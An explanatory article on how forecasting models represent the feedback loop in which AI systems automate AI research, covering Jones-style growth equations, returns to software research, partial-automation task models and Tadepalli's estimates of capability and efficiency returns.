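# How AI forecasting models represent the feedback between automated research and AI progress

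## The loop and the quantities that models track

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. People used to do all of it, but AI systems now do a growing share. This can create a feedback loop in which AI systems help develop systems that are more capable or cheaper to run, and those systems then do more or better research. Forecasters model this loop with equations to estimate how fast AI will improve as it takes over more of the work. Their estimates range from a speed-up that soon fades to years' worth of progress in a few months.

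Writers use two names for this feedback loop, "AI R&D automation" and "recursive self-improvement", and not always in the same sense. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as "AI R&D automation". *Technical primer*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no human intervention, but the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term even where humans still do almost everything.

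According to AISI, AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one) now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and conduct experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. The share of work that AI does has grown quickly, at least by the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

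OpenAI's figures are more mixed. In September it reported that AI systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents, working alone, succeed at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model). Agents can finish some very long tasks and still fail many shorter ones, so no single percentage measures the degree of automation. CSET notes that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so outsiders also see the loop late.

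Forecasters take the loop seriously because software can be copied. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and GovAI suggests that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. That workforce can also grow without new chips. If 10,000 AI researchers running in a data centre found a way to halve the computing power each of them needs, the same data centre could run 20,000, and those 20,000 could look for the next improvement.

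### Where AI progress comes from

A developer can improve an AI system by using more computing power or by using the same computing power better. More computing power comes from spending more money on chips or from chips that do more per dollar. The three sources of progress are therefore spending, hardware and software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, cites GPT-3 as an example of progress that came almost entirely from more computing power. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent.

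"Software" here includes the structure of the neural network, the training method, the data, and the "scaffolding", the surrounding program that lets a model use tools or work through a problem in stages. Some software improvements let a system do the same thing with less computing power, and these are easier to measure. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Other improvements give a system new abilities, which nobody has a good way to quantify. The two kinds overlap, because a developer who learns to train with less computing power can use what is saved to train a larger model.

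AI research can speed up software within months, but hardware is much slower. By Ord's estimate, a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades to design, while a better method for pretraining (the first, general stage of a model's training) takes months and a better scaffold can take seconds. AI could help sooner with chip designs for existing factories, but making and installing the chips would still take time. AI research affects spending only indirectly, when better systems bring in more revenue or persuade investors.

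This difference in speed is why so much of the modelling concerns software alone. Forethought holds the stock of hardware fixed and asks whether software improvements could keep AI progress accelerating by themselves, a scenario it calls a software intelligence explosion. This assumption isolates the fastest part of the loop. Nobody expects hardware to stay fixed in reality, and new chips would add to the gains from software, so if anything the assumption understates total progress. Software progress still has physical limits under this assumption, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and training a new model takes time.

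### Labour uplift and the pace of progress

Models track both the inputs to research and its results. *Research effort* is the total input of human labour, AI labour and computing power for experiments. *Software progress* is improvement in AI with the amount of computing power held fixed. Models track it with a *software level*, A, which is usually the amount of useful AI work that one unit of computing power yields. In the data centre example above, A doubled. *Effective compute* is a broader measure that multiplies the computing power used in training by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both quadruples effective compute.

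Two further quantities describe how much AI is helping, and people often confuse them. *Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. The *progress multiplier* is the pace of AI progress with AI assistance divided by the pace without it, for either software progress alone or all AI progress.

Suppose a laboratory's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each doubled twice a year before AI helped, so its effective compute doubled four times a year. With AI assistance, effective compute doubles eight times a year, so the progress multiplier for all progress is 2. The laboratory is not buying chips any faster, so training compute still accounts for two of the eight doublings. Software accounts for the other six, up from two, so the progress multiplier for software is 3.

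The researchers' work must have sped up by more than software progress has, because they also need chips for experiments, and the supply of those chips has not sped up. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that the pace of software progress rises with the square root of each, tripling that pace takes nine times the labour. The same laboratory therefore has a labour uplift of 9, a software progress multiplier of 3 and an overall progress multiplier of 2.

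METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. Assuming that the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if AI caused the doubling, the labour uplift at the start must have been between 4 and 9. By now it would need to be higher, perhaps 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster and each further improvement takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally put their own uplift at about 12. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the estimate depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If the pace of software progress rose with the three-quarters power of labour instead, an uplift of a little over 4 would triple it.

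Cotra describes an uplift of 10 as putting a researcher in a "time warp bubble", where they live through ten days for every day outside and think, read and type ten times faster. This is a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way and duplicate work. Anthropic probably could not have matched it no matter how many people it hired. Yet by the arithmetic above, it makes AI progress only about twice as fast.

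### Four kinds of growth

A single multiplier describes one moment. Forecasters also want to know what happens as the loop repeats, and the possibilities are easiest to see by comparing how long each doubling of A takes. In the table, the first doubling always takes one year.

| Kind of growth | A's rate of increase is | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | First 20 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
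| Linear | constant | 1 year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | about 1 million years |
| Exponential | proportional to A | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 years |
| Doubly exponential | proportional to A × log A | 1 year | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 4.4 years |
| Hyperbolic | proportional to A² | 1 year | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | just under 2 years |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year. In the doubly exponential row, A starts at 2 and is squared each year, giving 2, 4, 16, 256. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the total time still grows without limit as the doublings continue, so A is finite at every date.

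In the hyperbolic row, the doublings take one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on. These times add up to two years, so A becomes infinite at the end of year two, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Any power of A above the first also produces a singularity. With A to the power 1.1, each doubling takes only about 7% less time than the one before, but A still becomes infinite after about 15 years.

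Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. The usual view is that the equation fits for a while and then breaks down, for instance because the software nears some ceiling. Even so, capabilities could follow a hyperbola through an enormous range in a short time.

Growth can keep speeding up without being hyperbolic. In Ord's example, A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, A would eventually outpace any exponential, but its curve would never become vertical. Ord thinks AI is more likely to follow this kind of growth, between exponential and hyperbolic, because hyperbolic growth would require the time for one turn of the loop to shrink towards zero.

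The shape of a curve also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating system. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Saying that AI progress is exponential therefore means little unless the speaker names the quantity. One advantage of A is that doubling it has a definite meaning, which is that the same chips do twice as much AI work.

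### From Good to the current models

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. According to Ord, the first mathematical versions came from the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec, in 1999 and 2003, who wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up the improvement of computer chips. In Solomonoff's simplest case, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, as in the bottom row of the table. Ray Kurzweil, though associated with the word "singularity", preferred the case in the row above because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

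The current models come mostly from economics. In 1995 Charles Jones published a theory of growth in which new ideas get harder to find and extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. In this theory, technology grows more slowly than exponentially if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to population growth, which kept adding researchers.

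Since 2023, forecasters have applied the same theory to AI, with AI systems as the researchers. The amount of AI labour equals the available computing power multiplied by the software level. The research workforce used to depend on population growth, but now it can expand through its own research. Forecasters use these models mainly to determine whether it expands fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

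### What goes in and what comes out

To run such a model, a forecaster first sets the starting conditions: the number of human researchers, the stock of computing power and its growth rate, and how much of the research AI can already do. The forecaster then sets rules for how labour and experiment compute combine into research effort, how effort turns into software progress, and how a higher software level adds to AI labour. The rest is calculated month by month. Each month's effort determines that month's software progress, which determines how much AI labour there is the next month. The resulting curve for A or for effective compute shows the progress multiplier at any date and whether growth is speeding up or dying away.

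Forethought's model is one of the simplest. It starts when AI can do all AI research, holds hardware fixed and relies on two historical rates: how fast software has improved, and how fast research effort had to grow to keep it improving. If software doubled more often than effort did, doubling software takes less than a doubling of effort. Once AI systems do the research, doubling software also doubles the workforce, so each doubling supplies more effort than the next one needs, and progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson judge that software probably has improved faster than effort has grown. However, they measure effort by the number of human researchers, who were also getting more computing power for experiments over the same years, so some of the improvement may be due to that extra computing power.

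Strictly, a curve for A shows how much AI work a chip can do. Ord notes that when this curve shoots upwards, the model has produced a "labour explosion", an immense number of workers who need not be any more intelligent. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, since the same workers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But efficiency alone may not improve every skill. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. On tasks without such a check, a system might fall short of human performance even with unlimited computing power.

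## How research effort turns into progress

The growth theory that forecasters borrow from Charles Jones replaced older ones in which a larger number of researchers meant a permanently higher growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this. In the notation that AI forecasters now use, Jones's equation for technological progress is

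dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where the sign ^ means "to the power of". Jones was writing about technology in general, and forecasters let A stand for the software level. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. L is research effort, which in the simplest models is labour alone, and δ (delta) measures how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the parallel-work penalty. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists usually put it lower, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory with twice the inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but a second copy of a research paper is worth nothing. With λ at 0.6, doubling the staff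 raises the pace of progress by 52%, and making progress four times as fast takes ten times the staff.

The other exponent contains β (beta), the idea difficulty. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so further progress gets harder as A rises. The effect is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which turns the left-hand side into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

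Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses this form. If β were zero, progress would never get harder, and a fixed staff would improve software by the same percentage every year. A larger staff would then permanently raise the growth rate, as in the older theories. With β at 0.5, the growth rate a fixed staff can achieve falls by 29% each time A doubles.

### Why a laboratory has to keep hiring

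Suppose a laboratory's staff stays the same size and β is 0.5. If the first doubling of A takes one year, the next four take 1.4, 2, 2.8 and 4 years. A keeps growing, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

To hold A's growth rate steady, the laboratory must hire fast enough for L^λ to rise as quickly as A^β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, that means 78% more researchers for every doubling of A. If the staff keeps growing exponentially, A also grows exponentially, at r times the staff's growth rate, where r is the returns to software research and equals λ ÷ β. In this example r is 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, so if the staff doubles every two years, A doubles every 20 months.

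Progress returns to its steady rate after a disturbance. If A grows faster than this rate, ideas become harder to find faster than the laboratory can hire, and progress slows. A single burst of hiring therefore speeds up progress only temporarily. If the laboratory doubled its staff overnight and then went back to hiring at the old rate, progress would at first be 52% faster, but the gain would fade. The level of A would stay higher, eventually reaching about 2.3 times what it would otherwise have been. Jones tied long-run economic growth to population growth because a one-time increase in researchers doesn't permanently speed up progress.

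Researchers can also use the link between the two rates to infer r from history without knowing λ or β. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that during steady growth, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. If a field's software doubles every year while its research effort doubles every two years, its r is 2. Forethought instead defines r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The two definitions agree when growth is steady, because cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as yearly effort.

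### When AI does the research

Forethought uses a toy model to illustrate what can happen when AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. In the model, progress consists of writing papers. It starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The papers contain ways to run AI researchers on less computing power. After enough papers, the same hardware can run two researchers, then four, and so on, each as productive as the first.

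In one version, the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, the second takes 6 and the third takes 18. A single researcher writes the first 2 papers in two months, two researchers write the next 6 in three months, and four researchers write the next 18 in four and a half months. Each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last but has only twice as many researchers, so it takes 50% longer, a pattern forecasters call a "fizzle".

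Eth and Davidson then change one number, so that the work needed for each doubling rises by only half, from 2 papers to 3 and then to 4.5. The doublings now take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Returns still diminish, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If the pattern continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

The dividing line between the two outcomes is where total work must double for each doubling of efficiency, because the workforce also doubles each time. At that point, r is 1. In the fizzle, total work must triple for each doubling of efficiency, so doubling the work produces only about 0.63 of a doubling in efficiency, and r is 0.63. In the explosive version, r is about 1.7.

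The Jones equation gives the same threshold. AI labour is computing power, C, times the software level, A, and putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Since C is fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, and the exponent 1 + λ − β determines how the rate of progress changes as software improves. A higher software level affects further progress directly by making ideas harder to find, which contributes 1 − β to the exponent. It also enlarges the AI workforce, which contributes λ. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as two feedback loops whose strengths add up.

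If the exponent is above one, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential, and if it is below one, growth slows. The exponent is above one when λ is greater than β, or equivalently, when r is greater than one.

The hiring example shows why. With r at 1.2, steady growth requires 78% more researchers for each doubling of A. When the researchers are AI systems, each doubling of A supplies 100% more of them, so progress speeds up. With λ still at 0.6 but β at 0.75, r is 0.8 and steady growth requires 138% more researchers per doubling. Each doubling still supplies only 100% more, so progress slows.

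The papers define r in two ways. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, whereas GovAI, Epoch AI and Forethought use it for λ ÷ β, which is its meaning here. The inconsistency is easy to miss because both quantities equal one when λ equals β, but they differ at other values. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is 1.3 by Ord's definition and 2 by the other.

This derivation treats labour as the only input to research. Epoch AI warns that experiments probably matter a great deal too, and that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if software progress does not greatly reduce the resources they require.

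### How quickly the doublings speed up

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling always takes one month.

| β | r | Exponent on A | 2nd doubling (months) | 5th | 10th | First ten together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 4.7 | about 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 7.5 | about 15 |
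| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.11 | 1.52 | 2.55 | 17 | no limit |

With β at 0.5, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take a finite time, about 15 times as long as the first. With β at 0.3, each doubling takes 81% as long as the last, and the total is about 5 times as long as the first. With β at 0.75, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last, and the total time grows without limit.

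Whether r is above or below the threshold matters less at first than it does later. The first five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take 4.4 months when r is 1.2 and 6.2 months when r is 0.8. An outside observer with noisy measurements could easily fail to tell which of the two was under way. The tenth doubling takes about half a month when r is 1.2 and about two and a half months when r is 0.8.

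Progress that eventually fizzles can also be fast at first. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7, the first doubling of software takes a month, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is very roughly as fast as the best AI systems were improving in early 2025, counting gains from new chips and higher spending. In their scenario, however, AI systems could already do all AI research when the 30-fold improvement began.

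The exponential growth in the row with r at exactly 1 seems unlikely to arise by coincidence, but Eth and Davidson suggest that politics could keep growth close to exponential whatever the underlying returns. People could put up barriers when AI progress seemed too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the Covid pandemic.

r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and the gap λ − β determines how sharply, so two cases with the same r can have very different speeds. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is 2, as in the top row of the table, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, as in the second row. The speedup is small because a low λ means researchers mostly duplicate each other's work, so they gain little from the extra colleagues that each doubling brings.

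The value of λ matters when comparing published projections. Forethought's illustrations leave out duplication, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so if the first takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If λ were 0.6 instead, with the same r, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last.

In a worked example from GovAI, each doubling also takes 76% as long as the one before, even though r is much lower, at about 1.4. The example uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, so working in parallel brings a gain instead of a penalty. If λ were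 0.6 and r stayed the same, reaching a tenfold pace would take about three years. An estimate of r, even one well above one, is therefore not enough to predict when an explosion would happen.

All these times are also proportional to the time the first doubling takes, which r does not determine. GovAI starts its example from roughly today's pace. Forethought expects full automation to cause an initial jump in the pace of progress, because the AI workforce would be much larger than the human one, and guesses that the doubling time would fall from about six months to one or two. The size of that jump depends on λ. If labour were the only input, a workforce 100 times as large would speed up progress about 16-fold with λ at 0.6, and 100-fold with λ at 1. Any later acceleration would start from that faster pace.

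### Whether the exponents stay constant

The calculations so far hold λ and β constant while A rises a thousandfold or more. Forethought gives several reasons to expect a stable relationship between research effort and progress. Each idea tends to improve software by some percentage, so a steady stream of ideas produces exponential growth. If a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously, each further batch of solutions should take a constant multiple of all the effort so far.

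Many industries show a similar pattern: each doubling of total production lowers the cost of an item by about the same percentage. This has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. The evidence is indirect because it concerns production volume and learning on the job more than research. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a different relationship might fit AI better and could overturn their analysis, but they find the main alternatives much less plausible.

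According to GovAI, economists have tested these equations against growth of a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would involve growth many times faster. The equations also imply that unlimited labour would immediately produce unlimited progress, which cannot be right, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, raises this as a direct objection to a constant λ. Even a small constant λ implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory whose engineers are trying to raise its productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them run more of the tests in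 parallel. The amount of research effort a field can use at any given time is therefore limited, and only better technology for dividing and combining the work can raise that limit.

In Trammell's model, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can absorb. If the technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the software improves, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once, and growth then stops accelerating. An r above one is still necessary for an explosion, but no longer sufficient.

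Automated researchers may well be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything existing ones know, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. Hardly anyone has studied whether it would keep rising after that. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The team size at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work would show where the ceiling is, and rerunning the test with better coordination tools would show how fast it can rise.

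### More researchers or better ones

Replacing L with C × A is easiest to justify when A measures how efficiently a given AI system runs, as in the earlier data centre example. The model includes no other kind of improvement, and GovAI points out that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. If so, doubling the number of copies could do almost nothing to solve the hardest problems, and a model that counts workers would overstate the strength of the feedback loop.

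Copies of a brilliant AI system could run into a similar problem because they would share the same blind spots. Trammell says that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers should eventually be able to make AI systems differ from each other more than people do, but Trammell considers today's lack of variety a severe limitation.

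The objection can also apply in the other direction. When developers use gains in training efficiency to build more capable models, the resulting improvement in AI researchers may be worth more than a proportional increase in their number. GovAI's calculation assumes that doubling training efficiency has the same effect on research as doubling the workforce, which GovAI calls "potentially questionable". Forethought handles the problem by definition, counting a new capability as a doubling of software if it raises the AI systems' total intellectual output as much as doubling their efficiency would. This definition preserves the equation but doesn't provide a way to measure A.

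Cunningham and colleagues instead include the missing quantity in the condition for acceleration. In their version, progress accelerates if r multiplied by the percentage by which research effort rises when A rises by 1% is greater than one. That percentage is 1 in the simple model. If it were 0.7, an r of 1.2 would not be enough, since the product would be 0.84, but if it were 1.5, an r of 0.8 would be enough. They say that the returns to intelligence are poorly understood, but think it may be possible to measure the effect of better AI on research without first understanding intelligence.

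Ord argues that the efficiency model is a lower bound because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. This is convincing if the AI systems can already do research as well as people, which is where these models usually start. It is weaker if the systems still lack some ability that research depends on, because more copies would then add less than the model assumes, and developers would first have to work out how to supply the missing ability.

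## How partial automation speeds up research

Replacing L with AI labour, as in the last section, assumes that AI systems do all the research. At present they do only some of it, and the work left to people limits what the automated work can achieve. Economists model this by dividing research into many tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code, running an experiment and interpreting the result, and letting AI do some of them. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used such a model in 2019 to study automation across the economy, and forecasters now apply similar models to AI research.

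The results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. If σ is zero, nothing can make up for a shortage. A laboratory that writes code a hundred times faster but interprets results at the old speed then finishes projects at the old speed. Between zero and one, extra work on plentiful tasks helps somewhat. With cheap code, for example, a laboratory can try more variants of an idea and spend less time choosing between them. The standard formula is

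R = (average of r^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here r is the amount of work done on a task, and R is total research effort, both as multiples of their levels before automation. When σ is below one, ρ (rho) is negative, so the tasks that get the least work count most in the average.

Suppose σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1, and AI does a hundred times as much work on half the tasks as people used to. If people do the same amount of work as before on the other half, R only doubles, just as a driver who covers half a journey a hundred times faster still needs the usual time for the other half. If the people who used to do the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, those tasks get twice as much work, and R rises to 3.9.

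### The ceiling on research effort

However cheap AI labour becomes, R in this example can't go above 4. In general, if AI does a share α (alpha) of the tasks at no cost, research effort can rise to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times its original level. When AI can do 80% of the tasks, all the researchers can work on the other 20%, so each of those tasks gets five times as much work. If σ is zero, that is the whole gain. If σ is 0.61, the abundance of automated work makes up for part of the shortage elsewhere, and the ceiling is about 62.

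| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling with σ = 0 | Ceiling with σ = 0.5 | Ceiling with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 62 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 2,200 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

Nobody has measured σ for the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of the whole economy and allows for values from 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, the ceiling on the speedup from 80% automation is about 13,000-fold. Knowing that AI can do 80% of the tasks is therefore not enough to estimate how much research could speed up.

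Limited AI labour can also keep a laboratory well below the ceiling. With 80% of tasks automated and σ at 0.61, AI labour equal to ten times the human workforce raises research effort about tenfold, a hundred times raises it 32-fold, and a thousand times raises it 52-fold. Software progress speeds up less than research effort because of the parallel-work penalty. With λ at 0.6, a 62-fold rise in effort makes software progress about 12 times as fast, and a fivefold rise makes it 2.6 times as fast. These figures leave out the computing power that experiments need.

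### Why an explosion needs both capability and efficiency

Tadepalli uses the task model to avoid the simple Jones model's assumption that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. In that model, extra copies of an AI system can do more of the tasks the system is capable of, but no others.

In this model, AI progress affects research through *capability* and *efficiency*. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute, the computing power that runs the AI workers. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency, though most people would call it capability.

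The model keeps the number of people and chips fixed and tracks A, a general index of AI technology without natural units. When A doubles, the amount of AI labour rises by a factor of 2^η (eta), and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a factor of 2^μ (mu). The laboratory then divides its people and AI labour among the tasks to maximise research effort. That effort raises A through the Jones equation, and the cycle repeats.

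If efficiency improves rapidly but AI can never do more than 80% of the tasks, AI labour grows without limit, but research effort never exceeds 62 times its original level when σ is 0.61. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth eventually slows. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, in which the activities whose productivity lags come to dominate total cost. Growth also slows if the human-only share keeps shrinking, but too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

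AI might learn to do more tasks without becoming more efficient. If AI labour stays at ten times the human workforce, total labour stays at 11 times the human workforce, and research effort can't exceed 11 times its original level. Effort is already 9.9 times the original level when AI can do 80% of the tasks, so raising the share to 99% adds only about a tenth, because the laboratory is spreading the same AI labour over more tasks. As the last section showed, growth slows when the workforce is fixed and new ideas become harder to find.

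Tadepalli turns these two requirements into numbers that work like r:

efficiency return = λ × η ÷ β

capability return = λ × μ ÷ ((1 − σ) × β)

The efficiency return is the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and the capability return is the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same increase. In the long run, research effort grows only as fast as the slower of AI labour and the ceiling, so an explosion requires both returns to be above one.

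With λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and η at 1, the efficiency return is 1.2, as in the earlier hiring example. Whether progress explodes then depends on μ. If σ is 0.61, progress explodes only if each doubling of A removes more than about 20% of the work that only people can do. This threshold rises to about 44% if σ is zero.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion is possible even though AI never does quite all the research. Work on economic growth has usually treated full automation as a requirement for explosive growth, because any essential task left to people eventually holds everything back. Tadepalli's model avoids that result because the share of work that only people can do keeps shrinking towards zero. If it shrinks fast enough, a fixed number of people can keep up with a growing AI workforce. Evidence on the current speed of automation can inform this model but not Forethought's, which starts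 only once AI can do everything. However, Tadepalli's model isn't suited to what happens after full automation, which some experts expect within a few years.

### Inferring the automated share from task lengths

Estimating the capability return requires knowing how quickly the human-only share is shrinking, and no public data show this directly. Anthropic has sorted its model R&D into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

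He assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. The automated share is then the share of researchers' working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon. To calculate it, he also needs to know how researchers' hours are divided among tasks of different lengths.

Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution, which economists often use for incomes. Beyond some minimum length, the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), where a higher k means fewer very long tasks. He estimates that k is 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then divides the remaining human-only work by 2^1.31, or about 2.5, which automates about 60% of it. If people still had to do half the work, the next three doublings would reduce their share to 20%, 8% and then 3%.

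In METR's data, the horizon of the best systems has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Some of this growth came from larger training runs, which a model with fixed computing power has to exclude. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software, following a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. At that rate, software alone cuts the human-only share by about 69% a year. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling on research effort rises about 20-fold a year, or about 4.3 doublings.

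Tadepalli measures past research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 4.3 by 1.24 gives a capability return of about 3.45, far above the threshold of one, but the 95% interval is wide, from 0.60 to 8.22.

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli runs 200,000 simulations, each with a different set of plausible inputs. The median capability return is only 2.01, mostly because many simulations use values of σ well below 0.61. Capability passes its threshold in 85% of the simulations. Efficiency, with a central estimate of 1.07, is much closer to its threshold.

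| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both capability and efficiency | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The figure is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published estimates, which are noisy and describe past AI development. The simulations better support the finding that the efficiency return is lower than the capability return, which holds in 80% of them. If the model is right, rapid growth in what AI can do is therefore weak evidence for an explosion unless AI labour is also getting cheaper fast enough.

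### How far to trust task lengths

The evidence for k is thin. Tadepalli estimates it from 96 tasks that METR timed skilled people completing. He fits the Pareto distribution to tasks longer than four hours, but only 15 of the 96 took that long, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR estimates that 31 tasks in its suite would take a person eight hours or more, but it has measured times for only five of them.

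The estimate also changes with the starting point. A fit that starts at two hours gives a k of 0.73, and one that starts at one hour gives 0.52. With k at 0.52, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. If task lengths followed a single Pareto distribution from one hour upwards, both fits would give the same k, apart from sampling error. The estimate of k is probably also too high because research includes tasks longer than 18.5 hours and the sample does not.

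Tadepalli checks the estimate against other data. Tasks from 44 occupations in the GDPval benchmark give a k of 1.34, and software issues from experienced open-source developers give 1.87. But few of the GDPval tasks resemble AI research, and METR had asked the developers for issues that would take at most two hours. More fundamentally, METR built its suite to test AI systems on tasks of many different lengths, and that mix may be quite different from how AI researchers divide their working hours.

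A capability return of 3.45 leaves some room for error. With the other inputs unchanged, it would fall to about 1.4 if k were 0.52, or to about 1.3 if σ were zero. If both were true, it would fall to about 0.5, and capability, like efficiency, could be an obstacle.

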